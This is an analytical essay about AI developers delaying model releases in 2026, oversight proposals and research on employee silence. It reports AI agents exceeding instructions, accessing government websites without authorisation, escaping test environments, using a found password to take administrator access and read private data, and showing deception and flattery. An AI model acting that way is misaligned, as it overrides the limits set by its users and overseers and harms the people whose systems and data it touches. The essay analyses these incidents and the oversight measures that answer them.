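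### The reputation of a warning

A company can damage its reputation by being too cautious as well as by being careless. In 2019, when Dario Amodei was its research director, OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about fake news, impersonation and spam. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) still cites this against him. It argues that GPT-2 now looks primitive and "didn't destroy civilization", so people should demand evidence before believing the next warning.

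That is a fair demand, but GPT-2 is weak support for it. The article itself says OpenAI was worried about spam and impersonation, so the survival of civilization doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong. Later progress also doesn't show what people would have done with the full model in early 2019. Even if the warning was mistaken, we can learn little about a forecaster from one false alarm. In the invented example, about nine in ten of the first tester's warnings were wrong, and the company was still right to act on them.

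Other critics think the warnings are a sales technique. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's fears conveniently hurt his competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that regulation would favor Anthropic, because a large, established company can afford to comply more easily than new ones can.

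A company's motives affect how much evidence its warning gives an outsider, but they don't settle whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning. A speaker gives up little by saying in general terms that AI is becoming dangerously powerful, and the statement may impress customers. Holding back a finished product is better evidence of sincere concern, because the company loses sales. An employee who privately objects to a launch has no obvious marketing motive.

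An executive who delays a model because of a tester's impression has no figures to show the public, and critics may call the delay a publicity stunt or an excuse for a product that isn't ready. The risk of such criticism can hurt the tester's case for a delay.

Fear of a visible failure works in the tester's favour. An executive who remembers Microsoft's Tay or the GPT-4o rollback may listen to a tester who says a model will embarrass the company next week.

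Fear of damage to the company's reputation is much less help to a tester who thinks a model will slowly make some users dependent on it, because people may never trace the harm to the release. But the cost of a delay is immediate and easy to trace to the executive who ordered it. Concern for reputation therefore tends to strengthen warnings about conspicuous faults, which the company would probably have discovered soon anyway.

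### Proposals for common limits

Companies that each fear losing ground by waiting might agree to wait together. Amodei argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), giving two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which sped up progress, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He thought a more powerful swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

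His plan had three steps:

- Every leading developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would check that it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

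Amodei also answered the objection that a delay is useless if nobody uses the extra time. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. Current models show deception and cheating that researchers can study, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the earlier formula, he was claiming that a delay would now avert a larger share of the harm.

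Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

American competition law is a further obstacle. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned before Amodei's essay appeared that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Lawfare explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge most others by weighing their benefits and harms to competition. It considers a joint pause a hard case. The purpose of the agreement would be to stop the companies from competing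 to develop better models, and a court might object to it for that reason.

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the leading company should set the pace of development. These critics can accept that the danger is real, because an agreement that made AI safer could also protect the companies that wrote it.

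OpenAI has since proposed a number that such an agreement could be based on. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a September essay published by OpenAI that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". According to the commentary *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, he also believes that OpenAI can't do this alone and that enforcing formal safety bars will require international coordination. On 22 November, in "Perplexity and Intelligence", he proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

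Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's published values, which are logarithms of perplexity measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, or about 2.7 and 2.5 options if these are natural logarithms. An OpenAI model began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 2.1 options. The company expects further major advances between 0.68 and 0.70.

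Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or when it should take effect. Developers could go beyond it after reaching a milestone, and his example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which staff or software read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He wants the milestone in place soon because he thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that the proposal came just after Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which could bring new efforts to regulate AI.

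Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses of the measure. Developers use different training data and test sets, perplexity doesn't translate directly into skill at particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. Written reasoning also makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a considerably stronger system.

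A perplexity limit would not have caught the flattering GPT-4o update either, since nothing suggests that the model had become much better at predicting text. A common limit could help with hazards like this only indirectly. If rivals had to stop at the same point, an executive would lose fewer customers by giving a tester another month.

Somebody would also have to judge whether a new monitoring method is good enough for development to continue under the limit. OpenAI concedes that applying shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Companies that want to proceed would have a strong interest in a lenient decision, so the agreement would have to specify who decides and which side has the burden of proof.

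Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such openness reduces the risk of disaster from 56% to 42% in one two-team race and raises it from 33% to 42% in another. They suggest that teams could agree to move away from the dangerous equilibrium. A binding limit would be such an agreement, but when OpenAI published its figures, no other developer was reported to have accepted such a limit.

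## AI releases that were held back, and on what grounds

In 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos models from the general public for several months, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) and postponed training the next. These decisions show that a leading developer can stop, but they are weaker evidence that a tester with only an unmeasured impression of risk could make it stop, because in some cases the executives probably had measurements, and in others nobody has explained where the doubt came from.

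### Claude Mythos Preview

In October 2026 Amodei replied to a critic on X with a list of nine decisions that, he said, had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that one of them concerned the Mythos models, which began with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic first had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them.

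The hold was a little shorter than the four months usually cited. That count starts when Anthropic first had the models, and the company would have spent part of that time on testing and preparation anyway. The blog Tech Trenches dates the public announcement of Mythos to April, about two months before the general release.

Whoever argued for waiting could probably cite figures, because developers can test how well a model exploits software flaws. Anthropic later compared Mythos with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on this skill. Executives still needed judgement to decide that the safeguards were too weak in the spring and strong enough in June, but they could measure the hazard itself. By contrast, OpenAI's executives would have had to take the hazard of GPT-4o's flattery on trust.

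Amodei presented the wait as a choice and, in Constantin's account, cited no rule in Anthropic's safety policy that required it. The company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards in February, the month it first had the models. If no rule required the wait, customers and the public were relying on the executives' judgement of the risk, and the executives could have decided not to wait.

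Amodei estimated only loosely how much Anthropic gave up, writing that it "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic said that by October GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, a rival needed about eight months to come close, and Anthropic reserved Mythos for selected defenders for about four of those months. That head start was useful but short, and it was not completely secure. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement.

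The partners could see for themselves how well the models hacked, so outsiders had more evidence here than in the later cases. But the public depends on Amodei for the reasons behind the decision, and he picked the nine examples himself while defending the company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. Readers can't tell how common each of these is from Amodei's list of sacrifices.

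### GPT-6.1 Astra

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case to staff concerns stopping a release. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to security concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. The new version had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

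OpenAI did not explain who had set this bar or whether it was a number. Outside experts made their own assumptions about it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed companies stopping a release "when safety tests fall short", and Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, referred to a model that had not met its "safety threshold". Neither claimed to know how OpenAI had decided. Barez said the company had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation.

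Baronchelli explained the two behaviours at issue. An agent stays within scope if it does only what the user has authorised. It reports back accurately if it tells the user what it did, including anything it failed to complete. A developer can measure both, at least roughly. OpenAI had already counted how often its models attacked decoy targets instead of doing their assigned task, so it probably had some figures for GPT-6.1 Astra as well.

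Figures would not have settled where to set the bar for release. Suppose, hypothetically, that the new version finished 90 of 100 difficult tasks, up from 80, but exceeded its authority in three of them instead of one. An executive would still have to judge whether ten more finished tasks were worth two more violations. Persistence makes this harder because it can help an agent get past obstacles but also lead it to bypass restrictions. Jain's "quite" also suggests that the model narrowly missed the bar. Such cases leave the most room for judgement, since hardly anyone argues for releasing a model that has clearly failed.

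The timing also helped the researchers. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Industry executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Doubts about unauthorised behaviour needed little further support that week, whereas the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had no recent scandal to point to.

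OpenAI has not published what it lost through the delay, which came soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that he thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's version 6.2 appeared. This suggests that people outside OpenAI expected it to move on to a new version, but it doesn't confirm what the company did with 6.1.

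Baronchelli found it strange that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes it knows sometimes fail. The comparison is less apt when a developer only suspects a fault, because the hard question is then whether the brakes fail at all. He also acknowledged that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Barez wanted independent oversight and some way to find out how such decisions are made. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the cause. A developer could therefore hold a model back for good reasons, retrain it until the scores improve, and release it with the same fault.

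### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. These steps involved several decisions about different models at different stages, but some coverage merged them into a single six-week delay of a new model's release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, both describe the steps partly in this way.

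According to a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Anthropic had decided that these models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

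Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, with no end date. The reason, as quoted by Johnson, was that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" it believed more capable models needed. The company also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

A company can measure a classifier by counting how many harmful requests it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. How well the classifier must perform for a more capable model is a judgement, because it depends on how much harm each missed request could do. So the pause on releases, like the wait for Mythos, rested partly on measurement and partly on judgement.

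The pretraining delay was much closer to pure judgement, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic had to decide whether its safeguards would be good enough for abilities it could only predict. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. But the number of vulnerabilities fixed doesn't show how many remain.

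Judgement may more easily stop a model before its training run starts, because stopping then wastes less. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), a frontier training run can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. Once training is finished, that money is spent, customers are waiting, and an executive who wants to hold the model back has to explain why its good scores don't justify releasing it.

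The published accounts do not identify whose concern led to any of these delays. Amodei wrote of what "we" had decided. He and Anthropic's other founders are unusually free to accept the financial losses from a delay because, as Mowshowitz explains, they jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Outside shareholders who dislike a delay cannot outvote them. A tester at Anthropic therefore has to convince only a few people, who have the power to act on the concern, but has no one else to appeal to if they won't listen.

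### A delay without an incident

Amodei stressed that the pretraining delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. If so, the delay differed from the pauses earlier in the year. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it need not slow down. By early September, both companies had paused some training after incidents. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a popular commentator on X, who welcomed those pauses but hoped that next time the companies would act before losing control of anything.

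Even so, Anthropic had earlier failures to learn from. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes four evaluation failures that the company disclosed in its share prospectus. In sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours, models escaped from test environments that had been left connected to the internet by mistake. An early version of one model, given a task it could not complete, came across a saved password that gave it administrator access to another organisation's system. It changed settings there and accessed one person's private data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. An executive who had read those reports could think that the next model needed better safeguards without seeing a new incident.

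Nolan also mentions rumours that circulated in the days before the essay, claiming that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to break encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were overblown. The rumours are a poor basis for doubting Amodei's statement, but they show how hard it is for outsiders to know what a developer has seen internally.

### The prospectus and the price of waiting

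In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. Tech Trenches takes this to be the delay that Amodei announced a month later, in November. The dates fit, because the announced delay was six weeks and the original start was planned for November, after the filing.

The stated reasons for the delay don't match completely. NDTV reports that the prospectus gave the purpose as protecting the model's weights and intellectual property from theft. Amodei's essay also mentioned alignment work. Anthropic may have widened the purpose in the meantime, or it may have told investors only about the part that concerned the company's property. Better security protects the public, because a thief who copied the weights could misuse the model without any safeguards. But the weights are also the company's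 most valuable asset, which any business would protect. The alignment work is therefore better evidence that Anthropic accepted the delay for the sake of safety.

The prospectus also explains why delays are expensive. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that, in an earlier draft, Anthropic said new models drive customer usage and considered a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to compete. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of one quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

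Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so six weeks of revenue is about $7.8 billion. The delay will cost far less than that, because the company is still selling its existing models. It loses only the extra sales the new model would have made and any customers who leave for a rival in the meantime.

The loss of time may matter more. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks use up nearly half its lead. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so losing six weeks now would be like losing about 12 weeks at the previous year's pace. Tech Trenches reports METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, which makes the equivalent about 8 to 18 weeks.

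These figures are upper limits. Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Anthropic also kept releasing products. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering launching a model to counter OpenAI's momentum, days after Amodei had called for a slowdown. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It did not name the frontier models it was holding back, so customers could hardly have noticed that they were missing.

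Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but the rise had other possible causes. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, and funds that track an index have to buy any stock added to it. Their buying explains a rise late in the day better than the one at the opening, although traders who knew about the change could have bought early. Investors had also known about a pretraining delay since October. If it was the same one, the share price already reflected it, so the rise doesn't measure how much they expected the delay to cost.

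### Whether outsiders can check the delay

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and the company decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, in which case there would have been a gap before the next run anyway.

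There are reasons to think the delay is real. The Tech Trenches post is otherwise scathing, but it argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on the post thought that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public claim. Anthropic also made staffing changes that would be hard to fake. According to Nolan, it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. A hundred people are only about 2% of the roughly 5,300 employees the company had at the end of September, but they are a larger share of the teams that build models.

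Embedded evaluators could check the dates more directly. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access", but does not report that any of them had confirmed the delay. METR's earlier stay ended on 29 October, before the planned start of training. An evaluator who had seen the schedule before the company changed it, and the computing logs afterwards, could determine whether the delay happened. Confirming that Anthropic's safeguards had become good enough would be much harder, because the evaluator would need to know the standard in advance.

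### Critics who wanted a longer delay

Other critics accepted that the delay was real but thought it far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, called the essay a step in the right direction. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland believes that making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably depends on an international agreement. If he is right, a six-week delay averts almost none of the harm, however sincerely Anthropic uses the time.

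Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that for 14 days after training a new frontier model it would not use the model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards preventing a model from building better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei wants a law imposing a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, about five times as long. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumes that six more generations of models would follow once AI began improving itself, which he considers optimistic, so the waits would total only 12 weeks.

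Two weeks may still be useful, because it gives a tester who thinks a new model feels wrong a little time to look into it before the model starts helping to build its successor. But the rule covers only capabilities research, and Anthropic decides what counts as that.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, criticised Anthropic from the opposite side. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic was lobbying for rules that would apply to any model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Leading models use around 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the rules would also cover much smaller companies. Sacks called this obvious regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes regulation to hurt its competitors. If he has described the proposal correctly, his objection to the threshold is fair, but it has little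 bearing on whether Anthropic was right to postpone its own training run, because the postponement restrained no other company.

### The four decisions compared

| | Mythos models | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's new frontier models | Anthropic's next training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company held back | General release, from February to June 2026 | Release, from September 2026 | General release, with no end date | Pretraining, from November to January or later |
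| Who is known to have raised the concern | Nobody named | OpenAI's researchers | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Measurement or judgement | Hacking skill is measurable; the adequacy of safeguards was a judgement | Unclear whether "the bar" was a number | Classifiers are measurable; the standard was a judgement | Almost entirely judgement |
| Cost | A "significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | Not disclosed | "Costly", according to Amodei, but no figure | At least six weeks, partly offset by smaller-scale research |
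| Who outside could check | Partners could use the models | Nobody known | Embedded evaluators, in principle | Embedded evaluators, in principle |
| What happened next | Release with stronger safeguards | Outside observers expected a version 6.2 | Updates to existing models continued | Anthropic may extend the delay in January |

The decision that relied most on judgement came earliest in a model's life, and the company's chief executive announced it. OpenAI is the only company where we know researchers' concerns contributed to the decision, and it probably had test results too. None of the four decisions is a confirmed case of blocking a launch on qualitative signals despite good metrics, which OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update.

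### Which stops become public

People know about these decisions because somebody had a reason to disclose them. Amodei described the Mythos hold while defending Anthropic's record. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay to investors as a risk, and later to the public as an example of responsible behaviour.

Futurism is sceptical of Amodei's claim that in the summer of 2022 he chose not to release a powerful model because its risks worried him. OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few months later. A stop like this stays private unless an executive decides to talk about it. If executives overrule a tester and no visible harm follows, neither side has much reason to mention it.

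This can cause large errors in either direction. In a hypothetical example, experts give 200 warnings, and companies act on 60 and overrule 140. If companies publicise half of their stops and one in 20 overruled warnings leaks, the public hears of 30 stops and 7 overruled warnings. Experts then seem to prevail 81% of the time, although the true figure is 30%. If the public hears of only one stop in 20 and one in five overruled warnings leaks, it hears of 3 stops and 28 overruled warnings, and experts seem to prevail about 10% of the time. The evidence from Google and Meta came largely from leaks and lawsuits, so it probably resembles the second scenario, while announcements by chief executives are more like the first.

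Even a complete list of withheld releases would not show how much harm was prevented. No customer used the withheld version of GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody knows what it would have done if released. If attackers can use GLM-5.3, a rival to Mythos, with weaker safeguards, the harm they do will give some idea of what an earlier release of Mythos might have caused. But defenders have since had months to prepare, so the comparison would understate that harm.

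Most correct decisions to stop a release may turn out to have prevented nothing. The first tester in the earlier example gave warnings that were right 10.9% of the time, which was enough to justify a delay. If each of these four decisions had the same chance of averting serious harm, and the chances were independent, the probability that none of them averted any would be 63%. Even if every decision had been correct, a critic could then truthfully say that the companies had given up months of their lead and billions of dollars for nothing.

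## What happens to employees who object

A tester's doubt can stop a release only if the tester voices it, and employees often keep such doubts to themselves. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to tell a superior about an issue they thought important. Most of the 34 believed that colleagues knew about the problem and were keeping quiet too.

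The table shows the reasons they gave. Most people gave more than one.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
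| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

More people mentioned a bad label or a damaged relationship than mentioned punishment. Milliken and colleagues suggest that people fear being labelled a "troublemaker" because coworkers then stop trusting them and leave them out of discussions, which makes the job harder to do well. The percentages may not hold for other workers, because the sample was small and the interviewees were part-time business students who volunteered after hearing that the study was about speaking up.

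### Why doubts without data go unspoken

*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) studies the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* (Knoll, Neves and colleagues) summarises one of these as the belief that nobody should raise an issue without proof or a clear solution. A tester who believes this takes on the burden of proof before any manager has asked for evidence. Boisjoly told NASA that he was concerned about the cold but couldn't quantify his concern, whereas someone with this belief might never have joined the call.

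Knoll and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations. They found that co-workers tended to share such beliefs about speaking up, and that the shared beliefs helped to explain people's reasons for silence even after allowing for how open their managers seemed. A manager who sincerely invites doubts may therefore still hear few of them. The survey did not follow people over time, so it can't show how the beliefs develop.

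Medical staff also hesitate to speak up when they are unsure of the danger. Schwappach and Gehring (2014) interviewed 32 doctors and nurses in Swiss cancer units for *Trade-offs between voice and silence*. Junior staff who saw a possible error by a senior colleague often questioned their own assessment because the colleague knew so much more. Residents found it nearly impossible to object if their direct supervisor also said nothing. In a survey of rehabilitation staff, *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, the most common barrier, reported by 38%, was the expectation that speaking up would be ineffective. Therapists were more likely than doctors and nurses to say they kept quiet because the risk was unclear.

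The cancer staff spoke up mainly to protect a particular patient. None of them mentioned saving unknown future patients as a motive, and when an error happened too fast to prevent, they seldom discussed it afterwards. For an AI tester, the people at risk are future users whom the tester will never meet, so the strongest motive in these interviews is largely missing. A tester who has only an impression, with no failed evaluation to point to, also has to ask colleagues to trust that impression.

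### How silence spreads through a company

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) examines companies where most people withhold bad news, rather than individual decisions to do so. It traces this silence partly to managers who dislike criticism from below and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument, explains how employees then come to believe that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. For example, if somebody criticises a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events even if they are unrelated, and spread the story.

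This is a theory rather than a test, but executives at a launch meeting can easily mistake a lack of objections for unanimous agreement. Employees who have doubts may make the same mistake about each other.

Teams within one organisation can respond very differently to people who report mistakes. In a study of medication errors, the organisational psychologist Amy Edmondson heard from a nurse on one hospital team that nobody was afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake. A nurse on another team in the same hospital told her, "You get put on trial!" Edmondson later studied an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) reports that study and defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or asking for help.

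Edmondson interviewed and observed several teams, then collected surveys from 427 members of 51 teams. Members rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." They also reported how often the team sought feedback, discussed problems and looked for better ways to work, activities she called learning behaviour. Separately, 135 managers who received the teams' work rated how the teams learned and performed.

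Teams that felt safer reported much more learning behaviour. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in learning behaviour when members described it, and 35% when outside managers rated it. The second figure is more convincing because different people rated safety and learning. Teams that learned more also got better performance ratings, and teams with good resources and supportive leaders tended to feel safer.

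The results apply only partly to AI developers. Edmondson measured everything at about the same time, so good performance may have made some teams feel safe, rather than the other way round. She measured performance mostly by how well a team satisfied its customers, and in April 2025 the customers in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model. Her survey also measured how safe people felt within their team but not with executives, and a company that wants to hear testers' doubts needs them to feel safe with both. By some employees' accounts, members of OpenAI's Model Behavior team discussed sycophancy freely among themselves, but this did not stop the launch, because the people who decided were outside the team.

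### What an objection can cost

AI developers pay many employees partly in shares that become theirs, or vest, over several years. An employee who leaves early, willingly or not, usually loses the unvested shares. This gives staff a strong financial reason not to annoy the people who could dismiss them.

A tester's financial incentives can be badly out of line with the company's. In the earlier invented example, acting on the first tester's warning brought an average net gain of $37 million. If the tester expects executives to act on only one warning in ten, speaking up is worth $3.7 million on average, but the tester gets none of it. If the tester also has $2 million in unvested shares and sees a 5% chance of losing them by speaking up, doing so costs the tester $100,000 on average. A tester who cared only about money would keep quiet, although the expected gain to everyone else is 37 times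 that cost.

William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's Alignment and Superalignment teams for three years, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that departing employees had to accept a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to say anything negative about the company, or face losing vested equity that could be worth millions of dollars. He says OpenAI kept the agreements secret from current staff and refused to negotiate. Journalists exposed the terms in May 2024, and OpenAI withdrew them that month. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat of losing that much money can keep people silent even if the company never carries it out.

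Saunders points out that OpenAI could have dismissed a member of its Safety Advisory Group who objected to a release, then used the agreements to press that person to give up the right to discuss the dispute with the public or the government. He does not say that this happened. He resigned because he had lost confidence in the company's leaders, so his account is one-sided, but the withdrawal of the terms supports its main point.

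An employee who objects and keeps their job can still lose access and standing. Saunders lists being kept in the dark about important information and being isolated from power among the signs that an employee should consider leaving. A tester who no longer gets new models early also loses the experience that made their warning worth hearing, because they can't compare those models with their predecessors.

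### Leaving and objecting together

Experienced AI researchers can object with less fear of long unemployment than many workers, because rival companies want to hire them. This applies even to a single tester, though one person has much less bargaining power than the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Their threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs.

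Resigning protects the employee who objects more than it protects the public. Saunders thinks resigning is the safest default for someone who can no longer uphold their principles at a company. But if the most worried employees resign first, a later survey of the remaining staff would look more reassuring even though the models are no safer.

Saunders also describes a case in which employees objected together and succeeded. When OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework in 2023, the first version did not say whether the company would release a model it knew was at the "Critical" risk level. A senior executive suggested that one could imagine wanting to deploy such a model. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release models rated High or Critical unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted that commitment.

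These employees had no measurements of a dangerous model, because no such model existed. They were arguing about acceptable risk before a launch date was at stake, and the company could agree to a rule without giving up any revenue that year. They did not get everything they wanted, since the chief executive could still overrule the advisory group. According to Saunders, many, and possibly all, of the employees who pressed for the rule have since left, so later staff inherited it without them.

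In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and Saunders was among them. The letter asked companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
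- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. They were asking for protection they evidently did not think they had, even though OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms the month before. The letter's signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the group were not yet regulated.

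A joint objection makes it harder to single anyone out, but an executive can't tell from ten signatures whether ten people formed the view separately or one persuaded the other nine. If testers write down their own views before they discuss a joint statement, they keep the protection of a group, and the executive can see how many were already worried.

### Anonymous warnings in November 2026

The employees who spoke to Axios for its report of 24 November 2026 also stayed anonymous. They said that many employees had doubts about releasing Anthropic's and OpenAI's most powerful models, and that these models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

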